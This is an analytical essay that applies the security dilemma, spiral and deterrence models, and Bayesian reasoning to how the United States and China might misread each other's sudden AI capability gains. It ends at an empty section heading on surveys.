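# Sudden AI Capability Gains and the Inference of Hostile Intent

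## The security dilemma and what counts as a capability jump

When one country's power rises sharply, its rivals can usually observe some of the new power, such as ships, missiles or test results, but not the purpose behind it. They have to infer the purpose, and an unexpected rise often makes them more likely to infer a hostile one. Scholars of international relations have studied this kind of inference since the early Cold War, mostly with armies and nuclear weapons in mind. They start from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that states wanting only security can end up in conflict.

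The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to anarchy, meaning the absence of an authority above states that protects them from one another. Groups in this condition fear attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others, which frightens the others into doing the same. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament in a 1951 book. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis worked out when the dilemma is severe and when states can largely escape it.

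### Two neighbours on a river

Suppose two countries face each other across a river, and the leaders of both want only to keep what they have. The eastern leaders remember an old invasion and buy three hundred tanks, enough to repel any army that crosses. The western leaders see that those tanks could also cross in the other direction, so they buy tanks of their own, and bridging equipment in case they have to counterattack. The eastern leaders know that they never planned to invade anyone, so they see no peaceful reason for their neighbour to want bridges.

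Butterfield thought the trouble arose because the other leader "cannot see the inside of your mind" and so can never share your certainty that you mean no harm. An article on the website E-International Relations reproduces the passage. Jervis described what happens when a government forgets this. It assumes that its peaceful aims are obvious, concludes that only an aggressor could object to its arms, and treats any objection as proof of aggression. His example comes from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt the treaty was aimed at it should recall the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them, and Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By that reasoning, a Soviet complaint was evidence of aggression, even though a Soviet government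 that was only frightened would have complained too.

According to a 2008 article on Herz, *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, Butterfield saw no prospect of overcoming mutual suspicion, while Herz believed adversaries could come to understand each other's fear.

The security dilemma can lead both sides to arm even when nobody misunderstands anything. Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can trap a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. In the river case, suppose each government ranks the outcomes as the hunters do, from best to worst: neither side arms (worth 3), it arms alone (2), both arm (1), and only its neighbour arms (0). The order is Jervis's, but the numbers are only illustrative. If *p* is the chance that the neighbour holds back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better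 only if *p* is above one half, so two governments that both prefer a disarmed river will arm if each thinks the other is less than 50% likely to hold back.

Now suppose that sitting unarmed means conquest, and score it −6. Holding back is worth 9*p* − 6, and *p* has to exceed seven-eighths.

Jervis thought this fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. A country that cannot survive a bad surprise has to act on the first ambiguous sign about its rival, without waiting for clear evidence as a more secure country could. He pointed to the American quarrel over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to live with a Soviet lead, while advocates held that if the Soviets got there first, catastrophe was "all but certain". Both sides could have agreed on the facts about Soviet physics and still disagreed about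 how long it was safe to wait.

### Security seekers, aggressive states and two opposite policies

A security seeker is a state that arms only to protect what it has. An aggressive state would use superior power to take from others. Jervis usually called the security seeker a "status-quo power", and Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, called the aggressive kind "greedy". Glaser avoided the more common word "expansionist" because a government may want territory either out of greed or because it feels unsafe without it. Even an attack therefore does not establish what kind of state launched it. Jervis gave the example of France in 1799, whose leaders went on the offensive to break up a hostile coalition and keep what the Revolution had already won, though their motive made little difference to the neighbours facing French armies. Glaser added that a state can be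 both greedy and insecure, a type he thought the standard models leave out.

Jervis set out the two standard models, the spiral model and the deterrence model, in a 1976 book. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout, both trace wars to a mistake about how the other side will react, but the mistakes are opposite. In the spiral model, a government arms or punishes, expecting its rival to behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse, so the government decides it was too mild and does more of the same. In the deterrence model, the rival really is aggressive. The government makes concessions, expecting better behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally means its warnings, the rival does not believe them.

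An eastern government that accepts the spiral model would offer to pull its tanks back from the river, while one that accepts the deterrence model would buy more tanks and announce that it will fight. Either policy can be disastrous if the government has misjudged its rival. The British treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Jervis held that this policy would have been sensible towards a satisfied Germany but helped to destroy Europe. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* gives the American advance in 1950 towards the Yalu, on the Chinese border, as an example of the opposite error. American leaders did not understand that the Chinese government considered it vital to keep them away from the Yalu.

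A government deciding between firmness and concessions first needs to find out whether its rival is aggressive, but the MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists other considerations. One is whether the rival thinks of itself as aggressive, since a government that knows it is the aggressor will see a concession as weakness, while one that sincerely feels wronged may see firmness as malice. Another is whether the concession would make the rival stronger and so able to demand more, as with advanced computer chips today. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) applies the choice to American policy on China and Russia. If they are greedy, the standard advice is to build up military advantages, show resolve and weaken them economically, but if they are insecure, there is no such simple answer.

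Van Evera used "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception and "security dilemma" for tragic ones, in which a government knows that its arms will alarm its neighbour but sees no other way to be safe. Glaser tied the two more closely in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), which describes the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral. Van Evera's distinction matters because better information can correct a government's misreading of a rival, but it helps much less when two governments understand each other fully and are still afraid.

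### Whether attack pays, and whether anyone can tell it from defence

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. In practice, this depends on whether a dollar spent on defence can offset a dollar spent on attacking forces, and whether striking first is an advantage. The second is whether rivals can distinguish offensive arms and postures from defensive ones. Combining the two conditions gives four possible worlds.

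| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: security seekers behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but security seekers may find policies that suit them all |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, though aggression is possible; others get warning | Doubly stable |

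Europe before 1914 came closest to the doubly dangerous world, largely because leaders believed that whoever moved first would win quickly. This belief made the situation dangerous even though the defence actually had an overwhelming advantage, as trenches and machine guns showed once the war began.

Offence and defence have always been hard to tell apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat in the disarmament talks between the wars, joked that a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepted that no clean definition exists but thought that many cases were clear enough. Forts and fixed guns, for example, cannot be used to invade. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, doubts that such distinctions give much relief. He finds that great powers are always under the dilemma, that it almost invariably makes them compete,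 and that a theory built on the structure of the international system explains this better than one built on offence and defence.

If Jervis is right that the distinction between offense and defense matters, general-purpose AI is a problem because the same model can serve both. A single AI model (a program that learns its abilities from large amounts of data) may write software, translate, and help design a drug. If it can find security holes in software, a company can use it to patch its own systems and an intruder can use it to break into them. The difference lies in who runs it against whose network, which a foreign government cannot see.

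Several of the clues that Jervis thought useful also fail here. He treated immobility as a mark of defence, but a model is easy to move because anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the model. He noted that governments grow suspicious when a rival builds transport links with no commercial value, since these would serve only a military purpose. AI has commercial value nearly everywhere, so its civilian usefulness is not evidence of intent either way. Governments also infer aggression when a rival arms beyond what defence requires, as Neville Chamberlain did in January 1939 when he asked what further weapons Germany could want when it was already too strong for anyone to attack. For AI, there is no agreed figure for how much is enough for defence.

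Jervis considered submarine-launched missiles fairly reassuring because they threaten cities in retaliation and do little against the other side's submarines. A state that wanted to show restraint could give up research on hunting submarines, although he saw reasons why it might hesitate. A general AI model might one day be good at picking a submarine out of sonar recordings, and no government can give up just that part of the model. It can decline to use the model that way, but a rival would have difficulty checking.

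Whether AI favours attack or defence is less clear. In computer security, it may depend on how quickly defenders install their patches. AI therefore belongs in the upper row of the table, though people can reasonably disagree about the column. Jervis thought that in the milder of those two worlds, a state's arms spending would still be some evidence of its intentions. For AI, even spending is an unclear signal, since most of it comes from private firms.

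### Ability, origin and purpose

If an American official learns that a Chinese model, long a year behind the best American ones, has matched them on a difficult test, she has three separate questions to answer: what the model can do, how its developers caught up, and what the Chinese government wants to do with it. Observers tend to treat these as one question.

Even estimates of what an AI system can do are open to error. Jervis (1988) pointed out that governments misperceive capabilities as well as intentions, and a test score is only a rough guide to what a system can do outside the test. The origin of a sudden gain may also be unclear. The developers may have used more compute (the computing power that trains or runs AI models), found a better training method, or relied on distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and transfers part of its ability without copying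 its weights. Or someone may have stolen the weights of an American model. Purpose is a separate question, and the evidence for it lies mostly in what the government does, including where it deploys the system and what limits it would accept.

Officials who hastily infer a rival's purpose from a score assume deliberate acceleration, a government's decision to speed up a programme to gain a strategic advantage. This inference can go badly wrong in a case of theft. Suppose the rival stole its model's weights from an American company that has not noticed. American officials then see the rival make a year's progress in weeks, with no new chips or published method to explain it, and a huge secret programme may look like the only explanation. In fact, the rival's own research may be moving no faster than before. The theft is an unfriendly act, but officials who respond to it as a crash programme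 are responding to something that does not exist.

### A jump for whom?

A capability jump is a gain in a rival's measured or displayed capability that is much larger or faster than observers expected from its past trend. Whether a gain counts as a jump therefore depends on the observer as much as on the rival. Suppose a foreign company's public models solve 20 per cent of the problems in a test in January and 30 per cent in April. An analyst who follows the releases expects about 40 per cent in July, but the July model solves 70. If her forecasts usually miss by about five points, a miss of thirty is clearly a jump for her. An engineer at the company saw unreleased versions reach 45 per cent in May and 58 in June and expected roughly 70, so the same result is not a jump for the engineer.

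Part of any jump therefore comes from what the observer did not know. The rival's secrecy may explain some of that ignorance, and some may exist because nobody looked. A rival that gains steadily for ten years, as everyone predicted, may still end up far more threatening than one whose small gain startled the analysts. In the river example, the neighbour is less safe because of the number of tanks, not because of the surprise. A surprise does, however, leave an unexplained gap that people want to fill with a story.

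It can also be unclear who is responsible for a jump in AI capability. When a fleet grew, foreign observers at least knew whose decision it was. But private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, build most frontier models, the most capable models of their day. These firms compete for customers, money and staff whether or not any government has asked them to. Governments do fund them, buy from them and regulate them, so the state is sometimes involved. But when a company rushes out a model to beat a domestic competitor, it can look from across the Pacific as if the state is speeding up. Why do observers so often first assume that the other country is deliberately speeding up to threaten them, and what could correct that assumption when it is wrong?

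## What a rival's new capability says about its intentions

Observers are often right to become more suspicious when a rival's capability jumps. An aggressive government has more reason than a peaceful one to run a crash programme, so a sudden jump is some evidence of aggression. The strength of that evidence depends on how often peaceful rivals make similar jumps, and it can be worked out with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

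### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. An analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival state is aggressive and an 80 per cent chance that it is a security seeker. One spring the rival's AI models improve far faster than she expected. She estimates that an aggressive rival would have produced such a jump with probability 0.6, and a security seeker with probability 0.3. The chance that the rival is aggressive, given the jump, is now

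P(aggressive | jump) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 33%

Suppose there are 100 such rivals, of which 20 are aggressive and 80 are security seekers. If 12 of the aggressive rivals and 24 of the security seekers make sudden capability gains, then one in three of the 36 rivals that do is aggressive.

The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed event is if the rival is aggressive than if it is a security seeker. Here the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2, so the odds of aggression double from 1:4 to 1:2. If security seekers made such jumps as often as aggressive states, the ratio would be 1, and even a large jump would give the analyst no reason to change her mind about the rival's aims. She might still have good reason to worry, because a stronger rival can do more damage if it is hostile.

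Suppose that she can think of fewer innocent explanations for the gain. She doesn't know that a better training method can save a developer a year of work, and it doesn't occur to her that the rival might have stolen its model. She therefore lowers her estimate of the probability that a peaceful rival would make such a gain from 0.3 to 0.1. The probability that the rival is aggressive becomes 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08), or 60 per cent. She now thinks the rival is probably aggressive rather than probably peaceful, although it has done nothing different and her arithmetic is correct.

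Suspicion therefore depends on how many innocent explanations the observer can imagine. No analyst has a hundred rivals to count, so the 0.3 has to be estimated from knowledge of how such gains happen. An engineer who has watched several laboratories stumble on large improvements might put it higher, and an officer who has spent a career studying secret weapons programmes might put it lower. They could reason equally well from the same test score and reach opposite conclusions. Ignorance of innocent explanations is enough to lower the estimate, and psychological bias can lower it further.

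Luck or theft can produce a sudden jump in capability for an aggressive state as well as a peaceful one. Suppose they account for 0.2 of the 0.6 probability of a jump by an aggressive rival and 0.2 of the 0.3 probability of a jump by a peaceful one. An analyst who ignores luck and theft should ignore them for both kinds of rival, which leaves 0.4 and 0.1 and, with a prior of 20 per cent, gives a posterior of 50 per cent. She reaches 60 per cent only if she subtracts them from the peaceful rival's total but not from the aggressive rival's.

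The analyst can also ask what she would have concluded if the rival's capabilities had not jumped that spring. Her original numbers put the probability of no jump at 0.4 for an aggressive rival and 0.7 for a security seeker, so seeing no jump should have lowered her suspicion that the rival was aggressive from 20 per cent to 12.5 per cent. An analyst who takes a jump as a sign of a crash programme, and no jump as a sign that the rival is hiding one, will grow more suspicious whatever she sees. She may sincerely believe that aggressive states hide their progress, but then a jump in full view is weaker evidence of aggression.

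Sometimes an innocent explanation becomes more plausible as hostility goes on. In *Cycles of Distrust*, an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, successive generations of two groups interact. Occasionally one group mistakes a friendly act for a hostile one and retaliates, and the other group takes the retaliation as evidence that it faces extremists. Later generations cannot see how the conflict began, but they eventually realize that one this old may well have started with a mistake, so they stop treating each new hostile act as evidence of extremism. Governments, however, might fight before they reach that conclusion.

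### Kydd's arms race

Unlike the analyst's rival, real rivals care what others think of them, and they may arm because they expect to be misjudged. The American political scientist Andrew Kydd built this into a formal model of an arms race in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). Many writers had explained spirals of suspicion by psychological bias, and Kydd asked whether states that reason perfectly would also grow more afraid when a rival armed.

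Kydd's model has two states, each either security-seeking or aggressive. Each knows its own aims but not the other's. Each then gathers intelligence about the other, which is right more often than not. A state whose intelligence points to an aggressive rival is fearful, and one whose intelligence points to a peaceful rival is trusting. Neither state learns what the other's intelligence found, so neither knows whether the other is afraid of it. Kydd made the intelligence private because he saw no good reason for rational states to draw different conclusions from the same public information.

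*Arms Races and the Onset of War* (Arlt 2018) sets out the order in which the states then make their choices. First, each decides whether to attack. If neither does, each decides whether to build weapons, which cost money but raise its chance of winning a war. Finally, each decides whether to attack or defend. Whoever strikes first has an advantage. Kydd notes that without this advantage, two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

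If the first-strike advantage is not too great, nobody attacks at the start, and the states reach an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Aggressive states build and then attack. Trusting security seekers do neither. Fearful security seekers build, and attack if they see that the other side has built too.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of states are aggressive and that intelligence is wrong one time in five. A security seeker with an alarming report then puts the chance that its rival is aggressive at 50 per cent, and one with a reassuring report puts it at about 6 per cent. Aggressive rivals always build. A peaceful rival builds only if its own intelligence has wrongly reported the security seeker as aggressive, which happens 20 per cent of the time, so a build-up is five times as likely from an aggressive rival as from a peaceful one.

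| Observer's belief that the rival is aggressive | Before | Rival does not build | Rival builds | Rival builds, and observer is almost sure that nobody fears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting security seeker | 6% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Fearful security seeker | 50% | 0% | 83% | 98% |

In Kydd's model, both observers rationally grow more suspicious when the rival builds, even though neither is biased. Beliefs also polarise, as Kydd puts it. A rival that does not build must be a trusting security seeker, so suspicion of it disappears, while a rival that builds looks far worse than before, and worst to the observer who was already afraid.

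With these numbers, when two security seekers meet, both are trusting 64 per cent of the time and nothing happens. In another 32 per cent of cases only one is fearful. It arms, sees that its neighbour has not, and calms down. In the remaining 4 per cent both are fearful, so each arms, sees the other's weapons, and goes to war, although both would have preferred to be left alone.

The only change in the last column of the table is that the observer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance, rather than 20, that a peaceful rival is afraid of it. After a build-up, a trusting observer then puts the probability that the rival is hostile at 76 per cent instead of 24. An observer who thinks that no peaceful country could fear it has ruled out the main innocent explanation for a build-up. Acheson and Connally made this mistake at the NATO hearings. Officials in Washington or Beijing who ask why the other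 country is racing should therefore first ask how their own programme looks to that country.

The model's conclusion about war depends more on its simplifying assumptions than its conclusion about suspicion does. It assumes that states have only one chance to build and cannot negotiate. Arlt compares it with a model Kydd published in 2000, in which states bargain over something they can divide and are unsure of each other's strength rather than each other's aims. In Kydd's model, uncertainty can lead states to arm more heavily, but they never fight. The rise in suspicion requires only that aggressive states be more likely to build than peaceful ones.

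Kydd also asked when even a fearful security seeker would hold back from building arms, and so show that it meant no harm. He found that weak states, and states that stand to lose a lot from arms races and wars, are especially likely to do so. A weak state's arms might not save it from an attack, and could provoke one by alarming other states. If every security seeker holds back, only aggressive states build, so a build-up becomes proof of aggression. A rich and powerful state, as the United States and China both are in AI, has less reason to hold back, so observers learn less when it arms.

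### Arming that either kind of state would choose

States often arm themselves in ways that any state in their position would. Glaser distinguished between offensive forces that a state needs for its security and those it could do without. A country with an exposed ally may need to be able to attack in order to defend that ally, in which case a peaceful government would buy the same forces as an aggressive one. The purchase is then about equally likely from either government (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it reveals little about the buyer's intentions. Buying offensive forces that a state could do without is more suspicious, because a peaceful government has less use for them.

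Glaser thought even optional offence has innocent explanations. A government may want something to trade away in arms control talks, or its domestic politics may have produced forces its strategy did not require. Foreign observers have to know a good deal about the country to take these explanations seriously, so he expected even capable observers to judge a state more harshly for optional offence than for necessary offence.

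The quantity of arms can be just as hard to interpret. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, modelled two similar states that build weapons year after year and can attack at any time. Each would conquer the other if it were sure of winning, and each knows this about the other. In the peaceful outcome, they keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. How far they go depends on the advantage an attacker needs. If an attacker must have twice the defender's forces, both stop at two units. If it needs one and a half times, they stop at three, and if it needs 1.1 times, they stop at eleven. They also build more when each could add a lot before the other noticed. An outsider comparing two pairs of states could not tell from the size of their arsenals which pair was more hostile.

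In Fearon's model, a security seeker facing an aggressive state arms more, on average, than its opponent. The security seeker needs weapons to deter an attack, whereas the aggressive state has no reason to build a large army that it cannot profitably use. In that setting, a large arsenal is, if anything, mild evidence of peaceful aims. When the two states are similar, however, they build more the more they covet each other's territory. An observer would therefore need to know what kind of opponent a state thinks it faces before inferring much about its aims from the size of its forces.

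A rival's better general AI model is weak evidence of hostile intent, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a government planning a war and one that cared only about economic growth would both welcome it. The ratio would be higher if a military unit adapted the model to map the control systems of foreign power stations, although a government that feared an attack might also do this to deter one. Foreign observers can see a jump in test scores much more easily than this kind of use.

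### Whether intentions can be known at all

Offensive realists in international relations doubt that evidence about intentions is ever good enough to rely on. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, argued in 2001 that under anarchy, fear of what others intend can drive apart even two states that want only security. According to *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), offensive realists hold that states must act as if they were certain their rivals are hostile, because any chance of exploitation is too dangerous to accept.

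In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, Rosato (2015) argues that governments cannot reliably judge another state's intentions from its domestic character or its behaviour, and concludes that competition will remain the norm. In a later book, he examines cases that historians have treated as examples of trust, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He argues that even then the governments mistrusted each other and competed for advantage, and he expects the same of the United States and China.

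One argument for this view is that intentions change, and a state that is peaceful today may have a different government in ten years. Another is that aggressive states have reasons to behave well for a while. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, modelled states that repeatedly decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons. In his model, even aggressive states may hold back for fear of setting off an arms race. The more this fear deters them, the less an observer can learn from a rival's restraint.

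If Rosato is right, though, his argument applies to alarming evidence as much as to reassuring evidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, he holds that almost anything a great power does is about as likely if it is hostile as if it is peaceful. A capability jump would then be almost no evidence of hostility, just as a promise or a spending cut would be almost no evidence of peaceful intent. A sceptic can still favour arming, but cannot cite the jump as proof of what the rival wants. Officials who dismiss a rival's restraint as meaningless but treat its progress as revealing are applying a double standard.

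A government can also arm against a neighbour it thinks is probably peaceful. In the river example, a government that feared conquest had to be seven-eighths sure that its neighbour would not arm in order to hold back itself. If aggressive neighbours always arm and peaceful ones never do, a 20 per cent chance of aggression exceeds the one-in-eight limit, and the government will arm before any jump occurs. An offensive realist could therefore accept the analyst's calculation and still advise the government to arm.

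Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) replied to Rosato in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as his article. The fullest answer to the sceptics comes from Kydd's later work on costly signals, meaning acts that would be more damaging to an aggressive state than to a security seeker. The sceptics say that useful signals of this kind hardly exist, because frightened security seekers will avoid risky gestures and aggressive states will also make safe ones. Kydd answered that there is always a gesture of intermediate risk.

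Yoder and Haynes take from him a game in which two states deal with each other twice, first over something small and then over something larger. Each time, a state can cooperate or compete, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. A state that cooperates while the other competes loses 1, and if both compete they get nothing. A security seeker gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when it competes while the other cooperates. An aggressive state gets 1 when both cooperate and 2 when it competes while the other cooperates. In the first round, all of these payoffs are smaller in proportion to the stakes. Let *t* be the probability each state assigns to the other being a security seeker, and suppose *t* is below one half.

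An aggressive state does better by 1 if it competes, whatever the other side does, so it loses 1 times the stakes by pretending to be friendly in the first round. In return it gets a chance *t* of gaining 2 by betraying a trusting partner in the second round, which is worth 2*t*. It will therefore pretend only if the stakes are below 2*t*. A security seeker loses less by cooperating first, because it would rather work with another security seeker than exploit it. Its expected loss is (1 − 2*t*) times the stakes, and it gains the same 2*t*, from the chance of full cooperation later. It will take the risk as long as the stakes are below 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*), which is always higher than the aggressive state's limit.

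If each side gives the other only a 20 per cent chance of being peaceful, a first step whose stakes are 40 to 67 per cent of the later stakes will separate security seekers from aggressive states. If that chance is 10 per cent, the range is 20 to 25 per cent. Kydd is right that a suitable first step always exists, but the range narrows quickly as mistrust grows, and a government has to choose a step within it without knowing exactly how much the other side mistrusts it.

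Yoder and Haynes tested the game on people in a laboratory. Peaceful players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd had predicted, but they cooperated much less often than the theory implied. Even the best signals left them quite unsure of each other, and low initial trust made cooperation much harder. Yoder and Haynes concluded that worst-case thinking is incoherent as an account of rational states but may describe real people fairly well. Governments make decisions in very different conditions from a laboratory game, but officials with much more to lose seem unlikely to be quicker to trust.

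Kydd's answer also works only if each side can see what the other did in the first round. Outsiders can see that a shipyard has no new battleship in it, but they usually cannot tell when a company has decided not to train a model.

Even complete confidence in a rival's aims may not be enough for cooperation. In Acharya and Ramsay (2013), *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, the states are unsure whether attack or defence has the advantage, and each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate. A state whose estimate favours attack will compete. A state whose estimate only just favours defence knows that the other's may favour attack. If it needs better than even odds that the other will cooperate, it competes as well. A state with a slightly more reassuring estimate has to allow for that, and the same reasoning repeats until no state cooperates, however reassuring its own estimate. In many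 versions of the game, talking beforehand does not help. Yoder and Haynes point out that this is only cheap talk, so the result does not undermine Kydd's costly signals. The model still fits AI uncomfortably well, because it is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence.

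## Why people assume an unexplained gain was planned

The analyst in the worked example estimated a 30 per cent chance that a peaceful rival would make a sudden gain. Several common habits of thought lower such estimates, adding to the suspicion that Kydd found even among states that reason perfectly.

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, listed fourteen ways governments tend to misjudge one another. He drew them from diplomatic history and laboratory psychology, and warned that applying psychology to organisations requires great care because states are not individuals.

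### Other governments look better organised than they are

Jervis thought that people see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. An official knows that agencies in her own government bargain over policy, and that subordinates misunderstand or ignore their instructions. She sees only the policy that a foreign government settles on, so she looks for a single purpose behind it, even though she knows that no such purpose would explain her own side's policies. In American labour disputes of the time, each side also tended to think, wrongly, that headquarters controlled the other side's negotiators, and Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each thought the other party was the more disciplined.

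In the late 1880s, the American and German governments were trying to settle a quarrel over Samoa while their agents on the islands provoked each other. Each government tended to assume that both sides' agents were following orders. Each therefore believed that its own policy was friendly and that the other government was mistaking it for hostility.

The same reasoning leads people to see a company's hurried release of an AI model as a government's decision. Jervis noted that people tend to believe that an action that injures or threatens them was meant to do so. They also think they caused a rival's behaviour when they like it, but attribute it to the rival's own aims when they dislike it. If a Chinese developer slowed down after the United States restricted chip exports, American officials would probably credit the restrictions. If it sped up, they would be more likely to blame Chinese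 ambition, although the restrictions could have caused that too.

In *It's No Accident* (2008), the psychologist Evelyn Rosset tested whether people assume by default that an act is deliberate. In her first experiment, people read short sentences about acts that could be deliberate or accidental, such as setting a house on fire, and judged which they were. The half she hurried judged more of the acts deliberate. In the second, people described the same acts in their own words, with nothing to remind them that accidents were possible. They tended to describe even acts that are usually accidents, such as breaking a vase, as deliberate. In the third, people judged twelve acts and then took an unexpected memory test. They had better memory for the acts they had judged accidental, which Rosset took as a sign that they had thought harder about them. She concluded that people start by assuming intention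 and must make an effort to drop the assumption.

A staff of experts assessing a foreign AI programme over several weeks is in a very different position from someone reading a sentence about a vase, but working as a group may not remove the bias towards seeing intention. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on this bias and two others that favour hard-line policies. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. Neither putting a leader in charge nor having the members decide as equals significantly reduced the bias, and diverse groups did about as badly as uniform ones.

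Asking whether an AI gain was deliberate can also mislead, because someone intends almost every gain. Engineers want their models to improve, and people who steal model weights do so on purpose. It is a mistake to assume that the government planned the gain and that its plan was as ambitious as the result. A thief who copies a file of weights in an afternoon can produce the same test score as a national programme with thousands of staff.

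### Old beliefs and new evidence

The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the colours reversed, such as a red spade. People needed a longer look to recognise the odd cards, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Jervis thought officials similarly fit information about other states into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they feel sure of their beliefs. An unexplained jump in test scores is highly ambiguous, so people may interpret it in the same way.

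This habit does not always lead to suspicion. When the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway in 1940, they expected the ships to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted both that plan and an invasion, but the observers took it as proof that they had been right, and the attack on Norway surprised them. Jervis concluded that the longer two plans look alike, the more an observer needs to know to tell them apart. Gains from a stolen model and from a crash programme may also look alike for some months. After that, the thief's own researchers would have to produce the next improvement, so progress would probably fall back towards its old pace, while a crash programme would go on producing gains.

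People who fit evidence to their beliefs are not necessarily being irrational. Jervis compared the problem to looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball close by and a basketball far away can make the same image on the retina, so someone can pick the wrong ball without distorting anything. He also argued that Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, handled evidence much as Neville Chamberlain did. Churchill fitted each Nazi move into his own theory, which happened to be correct, without considering with an open mind whether the appeasers' explanation fitted it better. A government that revised its view of a rival after every odd report could not keep a stable view. Even so, Jervis thought that officials and scholars err more often by holding on to a view too long than by changing their minds too easily.

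Much therefore depends on what the observer already believed, and training affects that. In an experiment Jervis described, advanced students of police work saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Nobody could say which group saw the pictures more accurately. Jervis suspected that diplomats resemble the advanced students. Britons with professional experience of foreign affairs were more likely than others to oppose appeasement in the 1930s, but before the First World War the permanent officials of the Foreign Office had overestimated German aggressiveness.

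People also draw these beliefs from history. When Harry Truman heard that North Korea had invaded the South, he thought at once of the Japanese invasion of Manchuria. Jervis argued that people turn to events that mattered greatly to their own country, often before they have analysed the new case. An American looking for a precedent for a sudden technical gain will probably think of two government programmes, the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, and the Soviet programme that launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, is a better precedent for a gain made through theft because Soviet spies had passed on American designs, but the Soviet government was also running a crash programme.

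Timing also affects whether people change their minds. Jervis thought that people can absorb awkward facts more easily one at a time, because each is small enough to ignore or explain away. When the facts arrive together, the contradiction is much plainer and a major change of view is more likely. A rival that improves a little every month can therefore catch up while foreign officials still think of it as backward. If it makes the same gain in one spring, they have to revise that view. Their new estimate of its abilities may well be more accurate. But officials who have just found out how wrong they were may also wonder whether someone deceived them, and they cannot tell that from the facts about capability.

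### Assuming bad faith, and assuming that one's own good faith is obvious

The American political scientist Ole Holsti studied the beliefs of John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state under President Eisenhower. Holsti's "inherent bad faith" model describes an observer who presumes that another state is implacably hostile. If that state does something friendly, the observer dismisses it as propaganda, takes it as a sign of weakness or ignores it. Scholars have also seen this pattern in Israel's early attitude to the Palestine Liberation Organization.

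The effect builds up over time. An analyst might again start with a 20 per cent chance that the rival is aggressive, then see it make three alarming moves and three friendly ones over several years. Each alarming move is twice as likely from an aggressive state, and each friendly move is twice as likely from a security seeker. If she weighs both kinds of move correctly, they cancel out and she stays at 20 per cent. If she weighs the alarming moves correctly but ignores the friendly ones, she doubles the odds of aggression three times, from 1:4 to 2:1, and ends at 67 per cent.

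The observer could reply that aggressive states also behave well when it suits them, and some friendly acts do require so little sacrifice that she can learn almost nothing from them. The inherent bad faith model becomes an error when she gives the same answer however much the rival gave up, because then nothing the rival could do would change her mind.

The government on the other side often makes the problem worse by not explaining itself, because it assumes, as Acheson and Connally did, that its peaceful aims are obvious. Jervis gave the example of a 1907 memorandum in which the British diplomat Eyre Crowe justified containing Germany as a threat. Sanderson, a retired head of the Foreign Office, replied that to a foreigner reading British newspapers the British Empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone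 came near. Few of his countrymen could believe that others saw them that way.

Restraint is especially easy to miss. In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit which targets they bombed. Each wrongly assumed that the other side could see the limits it was trying to keep and its reasons for exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam. Neither could bomb as accurately as it thought, so even raids meant to stay within the limits may not have looked restrained from the ground. People in other countries may also overlook a company's restraint when it delays a powerful AI model or removes some of its abilities.

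### What surveys in China and the United States found

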